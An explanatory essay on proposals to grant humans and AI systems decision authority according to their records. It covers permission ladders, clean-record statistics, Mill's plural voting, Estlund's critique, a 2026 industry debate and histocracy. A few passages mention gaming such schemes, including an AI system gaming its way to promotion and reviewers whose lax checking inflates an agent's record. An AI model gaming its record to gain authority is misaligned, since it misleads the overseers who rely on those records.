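# Authority by experience: proposals that let humans and AI systems earn decision power through their records

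## What it means to assign authority by experience

Assigning authority by experience means letting the power to decide depend on what an agent, human or AI, has done so far. Authority here means the power to make a decision take effect, which is more than the power to advise. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) similarly places authority with whoever may turn a recommendation into a consequential decision or action. Proposals of this kind range from voting schemes to rules that widen a software agent's permissions as its successes accumulate.

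Suppose a claims handler with nine years in the job decides some of an insurer's small travel claims, and an AI system installed three months ago decides others of the same kind. Auditors later reopen 20 claims from each and find that the handler decided 17 correctly and the AI system 19. The insurer then gives the AI system more authority over next month's claims. If the handler does better in a later audit, the insurer gives some of that authority back.

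### Four meanings of experience

"Experience" here could mean time served, number of cases decided, judged outcomes, or underlying competence. The handler is far ahead on time served. The AI system has probably decided more cases, since software can get through more claims in three months than a person does in nine years, and it leads narrowly on judged outcomes. The insurer cares about underlying competence, the chance that each will decide the next claim correctly, but nobody can observe it directly.

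A record consists of decisions stored with a verdict on how they turned out, so only the 40 audited claims form one. The thousands of other decisions are experience too, but without verdicts they can't be used to judge how good the decisions were. Even the 40 verdicts are weak evidence of which agent decides better. If two agents are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their scores over 20 cases each will differ by two or more about 42% of the time, so a score of 19 against 17 is quite compatible with equal skill.

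Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence against treating a job title, or the years behind it, as a measure of skill at a given task. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A model read each transcript and rated the user's apparent expertise at the task in hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counted as a beginner. Sessions reached verified success, backed by hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time for novices and 28–33% of the time for users rated intermediate or higher. Occupation mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success in 34% and everyone else in 29%. The expertise and success ratings come from the same transcripts, which may inflate the link between them.

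Time served can also raise the authority of the wrong party. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom. Here the agent's authority grows with the user's experience. The users' growing trust may be well founded, or it may be habit.

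Inferring competence from judged outcomes depends on the judge being reliable. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose promoting an AI agent partly on how rarely a human reviewer corrects it. They concede that a low correction rate can come from good work or from a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully.

### Three forms of authority

A record can give an agent authority through a vote weight, which is how much the agent's vote counts in a group decision. But a larger weight does not always bring more power. Suppose the AI system has weight 3, two handlers have weight 2 each, and a simple majority of the weight decides. Any two of the three can outvote the third, as they could with equal votes, so the AI system's better record gives it no extra power. With the same weights but only one handler, the AI system would decide every claim.

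A delegation weight changes authority more gradually. It is the share, from 0 to 1, that an AI's recommendation has in a blended decision. If the AI system recommends paying €500, the handler recommends €300 and the delegation weight is 0.6, the insurer pays 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 300 = €420. A small change in the weight changes the payment only slightly. Blending suits amounts and probabilities better than yes-or-no decisions, where someone must also choose a cut-off.

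The third form is the permission level, a step on a scale of what an agent may do without prior human approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat the choice of level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also has five levels but defines them by how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume.

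A ladder makes authority depend on experience only when it has a rule for promotion and demotion, and such rules involve a good deal of judgement. For instance, *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) computes a readiness score as 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk and maps it onto six levels. The designers chose the three weights without empirical calibration, and the levels carry no concrete permissions. An agent's authority under such a rule may look like a measurement even though it partly reflects the designers' choices.

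None of the three forms covers influence. As Zheng and colleagues point out, an actor that controls which options and evidence reach the decider can shape the result without any final say, and a human approver who cannot inspect the evidence or override the recommendation has little authority in practice. John Stuart Mill's 1861 scheme for extra votes raises a separate question, whether competence gives anyone a right to rule.

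### The loop, and why it is a co-evolution

The same loop can set vote weights, delegation weights and permission levels. An agent decides a case and later receives a verdict, a judgement of whether the decision was right or wrong. The verdict updates the agent's record, which raises or lowers its authority in the next case. Designs differ in who gives the verdicts and how quickly. Some add decay, a rule that makes evidence count for less as it ages.

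However, authority also affects the next record. Suppose the AI system gets 80% of the claims because it did better in the audit. If auditors sample both at the same rate, it now receives verdicts four times as fast as the handler. If the insurer sends the remaining, awkward claims to the handler, the handler's score may fall even if their skill hasn't changed, and their skill may also fall because they get less practice.

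*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes such a loop in a simulation of predictive policing. Each day an algorithm sends officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers discover crime where they are, their reports go back into the algorithm, and it sends more officers to the same places. In the long run the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembles the historical data. The researchers behind the simulation proposed a correction that lowers the chance of sending officers to a district as crimes discovered there enter the data. The insurer's problem has the same structure, because its records partly reflect where it sent the claims.

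Humans and AI systems co-evolve, so a shift in one's authority alters the other's skill and record. Pedreschi and colleagues define co-evolution as a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other, and they study it mainly in recommender systems, where users' choices train the algorithm that shapes their later choices. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (2026) describes a more adversarial case, in which researchers used an AI tutor to extract a strategy against Go programs that outperform humans, then taught it to amateurs, who beat those programs. The programs had earned their winning record against opponents who did not yet know this strategy.

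### Competing frameworks, and proposals that give AI no decisions

Neither human–AI co-evolution nor earned authority has a standard framework, and existing proposals use overlapping words for different things. In *Human–AI Coevolution*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) sort AI use into four phases by how much people delegate (tool, assistant, executor, organisation) and argue that human development should be a goal in its own right. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) models humans and AI systems as partners in a "conditional mutualism" under governance. In the simulations, too little governance can lead to domination, and too much can suppress development. Neither proposal converts a record of verdicts into authority.

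Other proposals do let authority shift. *Cognitio Emergens* (Lin, 2025) describes three arrangements for scientific partnerships, ranging from humans directing the AI as a tool to full partnership. Partnerships move back and forth between them depending on the research context and how mature the partnership is. Zheng and colleagues come closer to authority by experience. In their framework, researchers review AI results closely at first and may delegate some decisions once evaluation has shown the AI to be reliable on similar activities. Repeated failures are a reason to revise the arrangement. The framework is conceptual, and Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested it in real scientific settings.

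Some proposals embrace co-evolution but keep every decision with humans. One is Robin's *The Symbiotic Co-Evolution Framework* (2026), which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Five AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, drafted it together while Robin relayed messages between them. The framework allows AI systems to "propose, analyze, and facilitate" but reserves constitutional authority for human deliberative bodies. It cites the drafters' conflict of interest as AI systems reasoning about AI governance. Under this rule, no record would give an AI system decision power, although the document leaves open what standing AI systems might have beyond advisory roles. Westlake University's *Human–AI Co‑Evolution and Agentic Research* likewise keeps goals and key decisions with human scientists.

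Under a flat prohibition, an AI system cannot game its way to promotion, and nobody has to work out statistically how many good verdicts are enough. But the prohibition governs only formal authority. If the human bodies come to accept nearly everything that AI systems put before them, those systems will have gained influence anyway, and without a promotion rule nobody may be keeping the record that would show whether they deserve that trust.

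"Experience-weighted attraction" is Camerer and Ho's (1999) model of how players in a game come to favour strategies according to the payoffs these have brought or would have brought, presented in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*. Despite its name, it is a different subject from authority by experience.

### How much a clean record proves

Many schemes promote an agent after a clean record, a run of cases in which no failure was observed. Surgeons have to interpret similar records. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported operations with no deaths or complications that such events can still happen. They recommended a simple formula, the rule of three, for interpreting these results.

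Let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one case. It gets through one case without failure with probability 1 − p, and through n independent cases with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

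Suppose the insurer's AI system had been right in all 20 audited claims. The exact 95% upper bound on its error rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. The shortcut gives 15%, but Eypasch and colleagues recommend it only for n above 30. We therefore could not rule out, with 95% confidence, that the system gets one claim in eight wrong. The auditors actually found one failure, which raises the bound to about 22% by the exact method.

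| Cases without failure | Exact 95% upper bound | Shortcut 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

When failures are rare and grave, the amount of testing required becomes enormous. *Certified Control* (2021) reports that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is below that of human drivers, which is roughly one death per 100 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports more generally that some systems need such high reliability that failure-free testing alone could not feasibly demonstrate it.

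The bound is the highest failure rate that the data don't rule out, and the most likely rate may be far lower, so the bound is easy to misuse. An insurer that budgeted for a 14% failure rate would expect almost three errors in the next 20 claims after seeing none in the last 20. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious bounds may backfire in later decision calculations, and recommends using all the available prior knowledge instead. For a new AI system, however, people may disagree about what that prior knowledge is.

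The calculation also assumes the auditors catch every failure. If they notice only half, a clean run of 20 puts an upper bound of about 28% on the true failure rate.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes that the mathematics also requires independent events with a constant probability. Independence fails when cases resemble one another. Suppose the 20 claims came from four storms, with five near-identical claims each, and the system handled all claims from one storm alike. The insurer would then have four independent cases, and the bound would rise from 14% to 53%.

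A constant probability requires, first, that the agent stay the same. People learn, tire and forget, and an AI system may get a new model, prompt or set of tools overnight while keeping its name. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, therefore treats authority as a reversible state and does not presume that an agent keeps its earlier authority after a relevant change. Discarding the whole record after every update would be wasteful, and some methods carry part of it over, but they require further assumptions. For example, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work on self-driving cars that uses safe operation before a change to argue for safety after it, assuming that the change was an improvement.

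Assigning authority by experience also requires future cases to resemble past ones. In an example from Shajari, a trading agent has earned authority under ordinary market conditions when a severe disruption arrives. The agent has not changed, but the evidence behind its authority may no longer apply, so the system can limit the agent to smaller positions, require human approval or allow it only to make recommendations. Promotion can also bring cases unlike those in the record. If the insurer lets the AI system decide large medical claims because it handled 300 travel claims without error, those 300 verdicts may be very weak evidence of how well it will handle the medical ones.

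## Mill's extra votes for skilled occupations

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed giving extra votes to people in demanding occupations. He expected manual labourers to make up the great majority of voters once nearly everyone could vote. He feared this would bring a low standard of political intelligence and laws made in the interest of one class, and he hoped the extra votes would counter both.

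Mill argued that a person may decide a matter that concerns only them, even if someone else is much wiser. When a matter concerns two people who disagree, at least one has to give way, and Mill thought it less unjust for the person with worse judgement to yield. In an election, nobody has to yield completely, because everyone can vote and some votes can carry more weight.

### Occupation as a stand-in for competence

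Mill admitted that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, but he thought large groups could be compared, so he looked for a feature that goes with intelligence on average. He would have preferred to test education directly, but England had no trustworthy general examination. Without one, he wrote, a person's occupation "is some test". He supposed that employers were more intelligent on average than labourers because employers work with their heads as well as their hands. He also ranked foremen above ordinary labourers and skilled trades above unskilled ones. He placed bankers, merchants and manufacturers above tradesmen because they manage larger and more complicated interests.

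People in these superior functions might have two or more votes each. Members of the liberal professions could have theirs at once if entry required a serious examination, and university graduates might qualify too. Mill did not fix a number of votes for each occupation and said he did not want to be bound by the details. He rejected property as a basis for extra votes, except as a temporary makeshift, because wealth depends so much on accident.

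None of this is a record, because nobody judges how well the banker votes. Mill infers competence in public affairs from competence at work, and competence at work from holding the job. Either inference can be wrong. A banker, for example, may know a great deal about credit but very little about poor relief.

### Three years in the job

Mill required people to have stayed in the occupation for some time ("say three years") before they received extra votes. He argued that success in a job is better evidence of ability than merely having taken it on, and that a waiting period would stop people from taking up an occupation in name only to get the extra votes.

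The second reason makes the three-year requirement an early rule against gaming. Without it, a man could become a partner in a friend's firm a month before an election and vote twice. Keeping up the pretence for three years would be more trouble than an extra vote is worth to most people. For the same reason, Mill would have counted a profession only if people practised it "really and not nominally", and a school's certificates only if the teaching was real.

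The rule does much less to exclude incompetent people. A merchant who trades badly for three years might go bankrupt, so staying in business that long is some evidence of competence. Three years in the job is weaker evidence for a foreman whose uncle owns the factory. Years of practice are also a doubtful measure of doctors' skill. Mill also doesn't describe any way for people to lose the extra votes if they later perform poorly.

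A waiting period deters people because they have a limited number of years. It would do little to screen AI systems, since a company could leave a software agent switched on for three years at almost no cost. A similar rule for agents would have to count work done instead of time.

### The limits Mill set

Mill wanted nearly everyone to keep a vote. He argued that it is insulting to have no voice, but not to have a smaller voice than someone better qualified. He also thought that voting educates people, so that holding authority makes them more competent. Political discussion teaches a labourer with a routine job that distant events affect his own interests, but Mill believed that it has little effect on people who have no vote and are not trying to get one.

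Mill would still have denied quite a few people the vote. Voters would have to be able to read, write and do simple arithmetic, and a registrar would check this by having them copy an English sentence and work out a proportion. He also excluded people who paid no taxes, undischarged bankrupts, and anyone who had received poor relief from the parish in roughly the past five years. He would have liked voters to know some history and geography too, but he thought any attempt to test this would lead to "partiality, chicanery, and every kind of fraud".

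A further limit was absolute. The people with extra votes, or the class to which most of them belonged, must never be able to outvote the rest of the community by means of those votes. Let s be the share of voters who have extra votes, and k the number of votes each of them casts. Everyone else casts one. The privileged group stays in the minority only if

k × s < 1 − s, and so k < (1 − s)/s.

If one voter in ten qualifies, each can have up to eight votes before the group holds half of the total. If one in five qualifies, the maximum is three. Once a third of voters qualify, even a second vote each gives them half. Mill also insisted that the poorest person be able to earn extra votes by passing a voluntary examination, so the number of extra votes per person would have to fall as education spread, and would reach zero well before most people were educated.

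Finally, voters had to be able to understand and accept the reasons for giving some people extra votes. Mill did not regard plural voting as a necessary evil. Even if equal voting turned out well, he would have objected to a constitution that declares ignorant people entitled to as much power as knowledgeable ones.

### From knowing better to deciding for others

The main objection to Mill accepts most of what he assumes. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund agrees that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which these are. But even if Ann knows better than Ben what the law should be, it does not follow that Ann may decide for Ben. Estlund calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Mill's defenders therefore have to argue separately that whoever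 knows best has a right to rule.

Estlund uses "authority" to mean a moral power to require things of others, which is more than the power to make a decision take effect. A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than from her own knowledge, and the patient may refuse even when refusing is a mistake. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so political experts cannot claim authority over them on the same basis.

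The insurer's AI system is closer to the doctor than to Mill's banker. The insurer already has the power to decide claims under its contracts and can delegate some of it, so the AI system's record only has to give the insurer a reason to choose it as the delegate. In Mill's scheme, the banker's competence has to justify power over people who never agreed to the arrangement.

In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online journal Cato Unbound, Estlund tested the missing premise, that those who know best may rule, by applying it to religion. The premise implies that if Catholicism is correct, Catholics have a right to rule everyone else. Most non-Catholics would reject this implication, and they would not expect to have to refute Catholic doctrine first.

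Estlund holds that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Mistaken views qualify unless they are crazy or vicious, so a racist cannot block a law by objecting to equality. He conjectures that any claim that one group of citizens is politically wiser than another will meet some qualified objection, even when the claim is true.

Competence still matters. If fairness were all that mattered, Estlund points out, we could flip a coin instead of holding an election. He compares democracy with a jury trial. A properly conducted trial binds us even when the jury gets the verdict wrong, but it would not do so if juries were no better than chance. Democracy similarly needs to be better than random and better than any other procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view, but it need not be more accurate than rule by experts.

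The argument depends heavily on which views count as qualified, and Estlund does not define this precisely. In an earlier reply to Mill, *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), he acknowledges that he assumes without argument that people may reasonably reject claims to superior political wisdom. ("Epistocracy" means rule by those who know.) Someone who thinks it unreasonable to deny that educated voters choose better will not accept this assumption.

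### Biases that come with competence

*Why Not Epistocracy?* also contains a more specific worry. Estlund grants that a good education helps people rule more wisely, other things being equal. But the people who get an education may share some other feature that makes their judgement worse, and extra votes would increase the effect of that feature too.

For example, suppose people vote correctly 60% of the time, education adds 10 percentage points, and being wealthy subtracts 20 because the wealthy misjudge how policies affect others. If 80% of the educated and 20% of the rest are wealthy, the educated vote correctly 60 + 10 − 16 = 54% of the time and the rest 60 − 4 = 56%, even though education improves the judgment of everyone who receives it.

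One remedy is to give extra votes only to a sample of the educated that matches the population in race, class and gender. Estlund replies that the sample may still contain too many people with prejudices that nobody can test for in practice, or with distorting features that nobody has thought of yet. Because privileged groups have so often claimed to be wiser than others, he does not think this suspicion unreasonable, and under his condition a reasonable suspicion is enough to defeat the scheme. He cites the literacy tests once used in the American South as competence tests that carried a racial bias. Mill's registrar would also have given a literacy test, by having people copy a sentence.

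Ingham and Wiens extend the objection to any procedure that selects voters by observed competence. The voters it selects may be more likely than the others to have attributes that reduce their chance of voting correctly.

In my example, a true record of judged votes would reveal the problem by showing 54% against 56%, because outcomes reflect the harm done by bias as well as the benefit of education, whereas a diploma reflects only the benefit. So Estlund's worry seems to be a stronger objection to using occupations and examinations than to using judged outcomes. It still applies to judged outcomes, though, because the people who give the verdicts may share the bias, and a bias that did no damage on past questions may do damage on the next one.

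### Replies to Estlund

Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" seems a much more satisfactory reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's condition comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Estlund agreed that a majority bosses people too. In *On Bosses* (2006) he said that "What makes you boss?" can sometimes have a good answer, but he denied that knowing best is one.

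In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan (2011) tries to avoid the fallacy by asking what gives ignorant voters authority, since they also hold a small share of power over every other citizen. He argues that incompetence is a reason to withhold power, which he calls the anti-authority tenet, but does not claim that knowledge entitles anyone to it.

He supports this with three imaginary juries. The first ignores the evidence, the second convicts because of a bizarre conspiracy theory, and the third convicts the defendant for being Muslim. None of them has a right to be obeyed, even if the defendant is guilty. Brennan concludes that people have a right not to have serious decisions forced on them by incompetent bodies or in an incompetent way, and he applies this to electorates. He would therefore restrict the vote to citizens who can show sufficient competence. Mill, by contrast,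 would leave most of the less competent with one vote each and give others extra votes.

Brennan's principle is awkward for authority by experience. Suppose a jury decides many cases well and then convicts someone carelessly. Brennan argues that the defendant can reject the verdict, however well the jury did in other trials. If he is right, an excellent record may justify choosing a decision-maker but cannot excuse a decision reached in an unacceptable way. That rule would be hard to enforce on an AI system if people could check its outcomes but not its reasoning.

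I find the reversal only partly successful. Taking power from some people gives more of it to the rest. If 500 of 1,000 voters lose the vote, each remaining voter's share doubles from 1/1,000 to 1/500. Someone also has to decide who is incompetent, and hidden bias can affect that decision. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* argues, however, that certain forms of epistocracy escape the objection that they would help the advantaged at the expense of the disadvantaged. The jury comparison is also imperfect, because a court can examine twelve people closely, while a competence test would have to sort millions on much less evidence. Brennan concedes that epistocracy appears to violate Estlund's condition, but defends it as less unjust than universal suffrage and likely to produce better results.

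A more radical reply is that good results are enough to establish a right to rule. Richard Arneson, in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, holds that when democracy is legitimate, it is because over time it has better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. This supplies the premise that Estlund found missing. If Mill's extra votes led to better results than equal votes, a defender of this view would not object to them in principle, and a record of results would bear directly on who has the right to rule.

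But citizens still have to recognise which expert will bring good results. *Authority and Expertise* raises this difficulty for politics in a plural society, where citizens may have no reason to follow any expert, or may have reason to follow different ones. No single expert then has authority over everybody. Citizens may also disagree about which results are good.

### Disputes over facts and disputes over values

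Suppose a town is considering a cap on rents, and its councillors disagree about whether the cap would reduce the number of new flats over five years. This is a dispute over facts, so the town can build a record from it. Each councillor makes a forecast, the town introduces the cap, and five years later somebody counts the new flats.

The councillors also disagree about whether lower rents for present tenants would be worth having fewer flats for future ones. This is a dispute over values that no count will settle, though it may still have a correct answer. Estlund takes that possibility seriously, and says that if some people know what we ought to do together, this is a strong reason to give them power. But the town has no verdict that both sides would accept. It could appoint judges, but then each councillor's record would measure how often he or she agreed with the judges. Giving more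 votes to those with the best records would give more weight to the judges' opinions.

Even when a dispute is factual, later events do not always show who was right. If the council rejects the cap, nobody will see what effect it would have had. If the council adopts it and construction falls, higher interest rates may be the cause. Schemes that weight votes by past correctness, such as Histocracy, therefore depend on factual questions whose answers later become clear.

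Most political decisions mix questions of fact with questions of value. The town could give councillors with the best forecasting records more weight in estimating how many flats it would lose, and then let everyone vote equally on whether the loss is acceptable. This seems to me the most promising way to save part of Mill's idea. Values would still affect the estimate, since someone has to choose whether to forecast flats, rents or evictions.

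### The argument of November 2026

In November 2026 a similar public argument began over AI. Madison Mills's Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her sources said some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, do so safely. Supporters cite self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all.

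Executives at rival companies objected, without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thought people shared this view because they saw the outcome as inevitable, whether or not they thought it good.

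Madison Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", and compared the question to old arguments for autocracy. This is close to Estlund's position, since it denies that making better decisions would give someone the right to rule. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Axios stood by its report,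 and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that his post did not address his previous remarks.

The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". Altman had used the same words about a gradual handover of society's future. Amodei had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He saw large benefits but also reasons to slow or stop some uses, for instance to give people time to adapt to job losses.

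His distinction between governing and completing a task does not quite match the distinction between values and facts. A self-driving car can build a record on crashes per mile, which is a matter of fact. Whether the law should then forbid people to drive depends partly on how much freedom is worth, which a safety record doesn't measure. Similarly, in life-critical medical decisions, an AI system could earn a record for predicting whether an operation will give a patient three more months, while the patient decides whether those months would be worth the pain.

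## Histocracy: votes weighted by past correctness

Histocracy gives each member of a group a vote weight based on how often their past votes turned out to be right. The idea comes from a 2012 post by the pseudonymous user HonoreDB on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. HonoreDB calls it "my own pie-in-the-sky organizational scheme" in *All of HonoreDB's Comments + Replies*. Mill inferred people's competence at voting from their jobs, whereas histocracy infers it from judgments of their past votes.

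The post's main example is a charitable foundation whose twelve board members review several hundred grant applications a year and fund a few of them. Software stores every vote. If the board later agrees on whether it should have approved an application, the software marks each member's vote as right or wrong. Alice has been right 331 times and wrong 59 times, and Bob has been right 213 times and wrong 110 times. Alice's vote therefore counts a little over 7/4 as much as Bob's, so four people with Alice's record can outvote seven with Bob's.

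The board members still evaluate the applications, and the computer only keeps score. The author also imagined companies in which employees vote on whatever they feel competent to judge and the owners give the verdicts. The post advises most groups to begin with non-binding votes and switch to histocracy only once it works better than their present system.

### Two formulas for the weight

The ratio of 7/4 matches a weight of −ln(error rate), where ln is the natural logarithm. Alice was wrong in 59 of 390 votes (15.1%) and Bob in 110 of 323 (34.1%). This gives them weights of 1.889 and 1.077, and 1.889/1.077 = 1.753. Choosing the side with the larger total weight is the same as choosing the side whose voters are less likely to all be wrong.

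That comparison leaves out half of the evidence. If Alice votes yes and Bob votes no, exactly one of them is right, so Bob's chance of being right matters too.

To include it, suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. Each member i votes correctly with probability p_i, whichever answer is correct, and the members' errors are independent. If yes is correct, the probability of seeing a particular set of votes is

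(product of p_i over the yes voters) × (product of (1 − p_i) over the no voters).

If no is correct, the probability is

(product of (1 − p_i) over the yes voters) × (product of p_i over the no voters).

Yes is the better choice when the first expression is larger. Dividing one by the other leaves a factor of p_i/(1 − p_i) for each yes voter and its inverse for each no voter. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the board should choose the side with the larger total of

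w_i = ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)).

Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same weights for groups of language models. Under these weights, Alice's vote counts 1.72 and Bob's 0.66, a ratio of 2.6, so four Alices can now outvote ten Bobs.

| Voter | Error rate | −ln(error rate) | ln(p/(1 − p)) |
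|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 15.1% | 1.89 | 1.72 |
| Bob | 34.1% | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| Someone who flips a coin | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Someone usually wrong | 90% | 0.11 | −2.20 |

The two rules give different results when Alice votes yes and two people with Bob's record vote no. The two no votes win by 2.15 to 1.89 under the post's weights, but Alice wins by 1.72 to 1.32 under the optimal weights. Alice is right in about 60% of such splits. A board of just these three people would decide correctly 81.6% of the time with the post's weights and 84.9% with the optimal ones, under which Alice's vote always decides the outcome.

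Weak voters make the difference larger. Under the post's weights, three people flipping coins can outvote Alice. The optimal formula gives them no weight, and it gives a negative weight to anyone who is usually wrong, because that person's vote is evidence for the opposite choice.

With good weights, a group can decide correctly more often than its best voter would alone. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider a group of five in which two people are right 90% of the time and the other three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five would be right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong member alone. Optimal weights raise this to 92.7% by letting the two strong members decide when they agree and the majority of the other three decide when they don't.

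A person's optimal weight depends only on their own competence, so the board need not recalculate it when somebody joins or leaves. The board does have to adjust when the two options are not equally likely, which matters a good deal for grants. If only one application in ten deserves money, the yes side starts at ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. Alice's vote alone could not overcome this, but Alice and Bob together could, because their weights add up to 2.39.

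A single score can also hide which kind of mistake somebody makes. One commenter described an optimist who approves 80 of 100 projects, including 45 of the 46 good ones and 35 of the 54 bad ones. By the same likelihood calculation, the optimist's yes should have a weight of 0.41 and the optimist's no a weight of 2.78.

Short records cause a different problem, because a newcomer who has been right three times out of three would get infinite weight. The post mentions Laplace's correction, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The newcomer's estimated accuracy is then 4/5, giving a weight of ln 4, or 1.39. Three correct votes would therefore still give the newcomer twice Bob's weight.

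### Earning weight on easy votes and spending it on contested ones

Board members can choose when to vote. A commenter pointed out that this rewards people for voting only when the answer is obvious or when they have a personal stake in the outcome. Being right on the obvious questions gives their votes more weight on the questions where they have a stake, so people with ulterior motives may dominate the hard decisions.

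Suppose Carol votes on 200 applications that almost anyone could judge and gets 198 right. Her optimal weight is ln(198/2), or 4.60, even though her record contains no evidence that she can judge hard cases. When her brother's charity applies for a grant, she can outvote two people with Alice's record and one with Bob's.

Carol would lose very little weight for a wrong vote. If the grant turns out badly, she has 198 right and 3 wrong, and her weight falls to 4.19. She could cast 33 wrong votes in a row and still have slightly more weight than Alice.

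The author replied that a good algorithm would consider the size of a record as well as its quality, and that a great one might give extra credit for being right when everyone else was wrong. Considering size would not stop Carol, who has 200 verdicts, but the extra credit would, because everyone gets the easy cases right. The extra credit could also reward people who oppose the majority and get lucky. Someone objected that without a theorem identifying the best algorithm, there was no evidence that an algorithm this good existed, and the author conceded the point.

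Other commenters proposed making old verdicts count for less over time, or capping each vote at ten times the weight of any other. Under the first proposal, Carol would have to keep voting on easy cases to maintain her weight, which would take little effort. The cap would not affect her because she has only seven times Bob's weight. Separate weights for each subject would help somewhat, but every subject has its own easy cases.

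The post warns that a subgroup could build up a large weight and abuse it before losing it. One safeguard it suggests is a strong prior assumption that certain kinds of action are wrong. If the board assumed that only one grant in 1,000 to a member's relative was justified, the yes side would need a lead of 6.9, which Carol could not supply alone. This safeguard works only against abuses that somebody anticipated.

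### Mistakes of different sizes

Judging decisions only as right or wrong leaves out how much they gained or lost. In another commenter's example, two research projects each cost 100. Project A has a 90% chance of returning 150, so its expected profit is 0.9 × 150 − 100 = 35. Project B has a 10% chance of returning 2,000, so its expected profit is 0.1 × 2,000 − 100 = 100.

If votes are judged by whether projects succeed, a member who always backs projects like B will be wrong nine times in ten. The optimal formula then gives this member a weight of −2.20, so their yes vote counts against a project. A colleague who backs only projects like A gets +2.20. A board that wants the largest expected profit but uses this formula would therefore take power from the person who picks the best projects and give it to someone more cautious.

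One reply was that a board willing to take risks should count missed opportunities when it judges decisions in hindsight. If a rejected project still looks like a good bet, the board should record the rejection as a mistake. That would fix the example, but it would make the board's hindsight judgments a matter of opinion. Even years later, people can disagree about whether project B was a good bet, though anyone can see whether it succeeded.

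### Voters who judge their own past decisions

In the grant example, the same board that votes on applications later decides who was right. Suppose Bob voted with the majority to reject an application, and the evidence now suggests that they should have accepted it. If the board concludes that they were wrong, their future votes will count for less. This gives the majority a reason to deny the mistake or put off the discussion, and they probably have enough votes to do either.

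One suggested remedy was a randomly chosen jury whose weights do not depend on the verdict. This removes the direct incentive, though jurors may still want to please powerful colleagues. A jury would also not help when voters can influence the outcome itself. For example, engineers who voted against a design but then have to build it gain weight if it fails.

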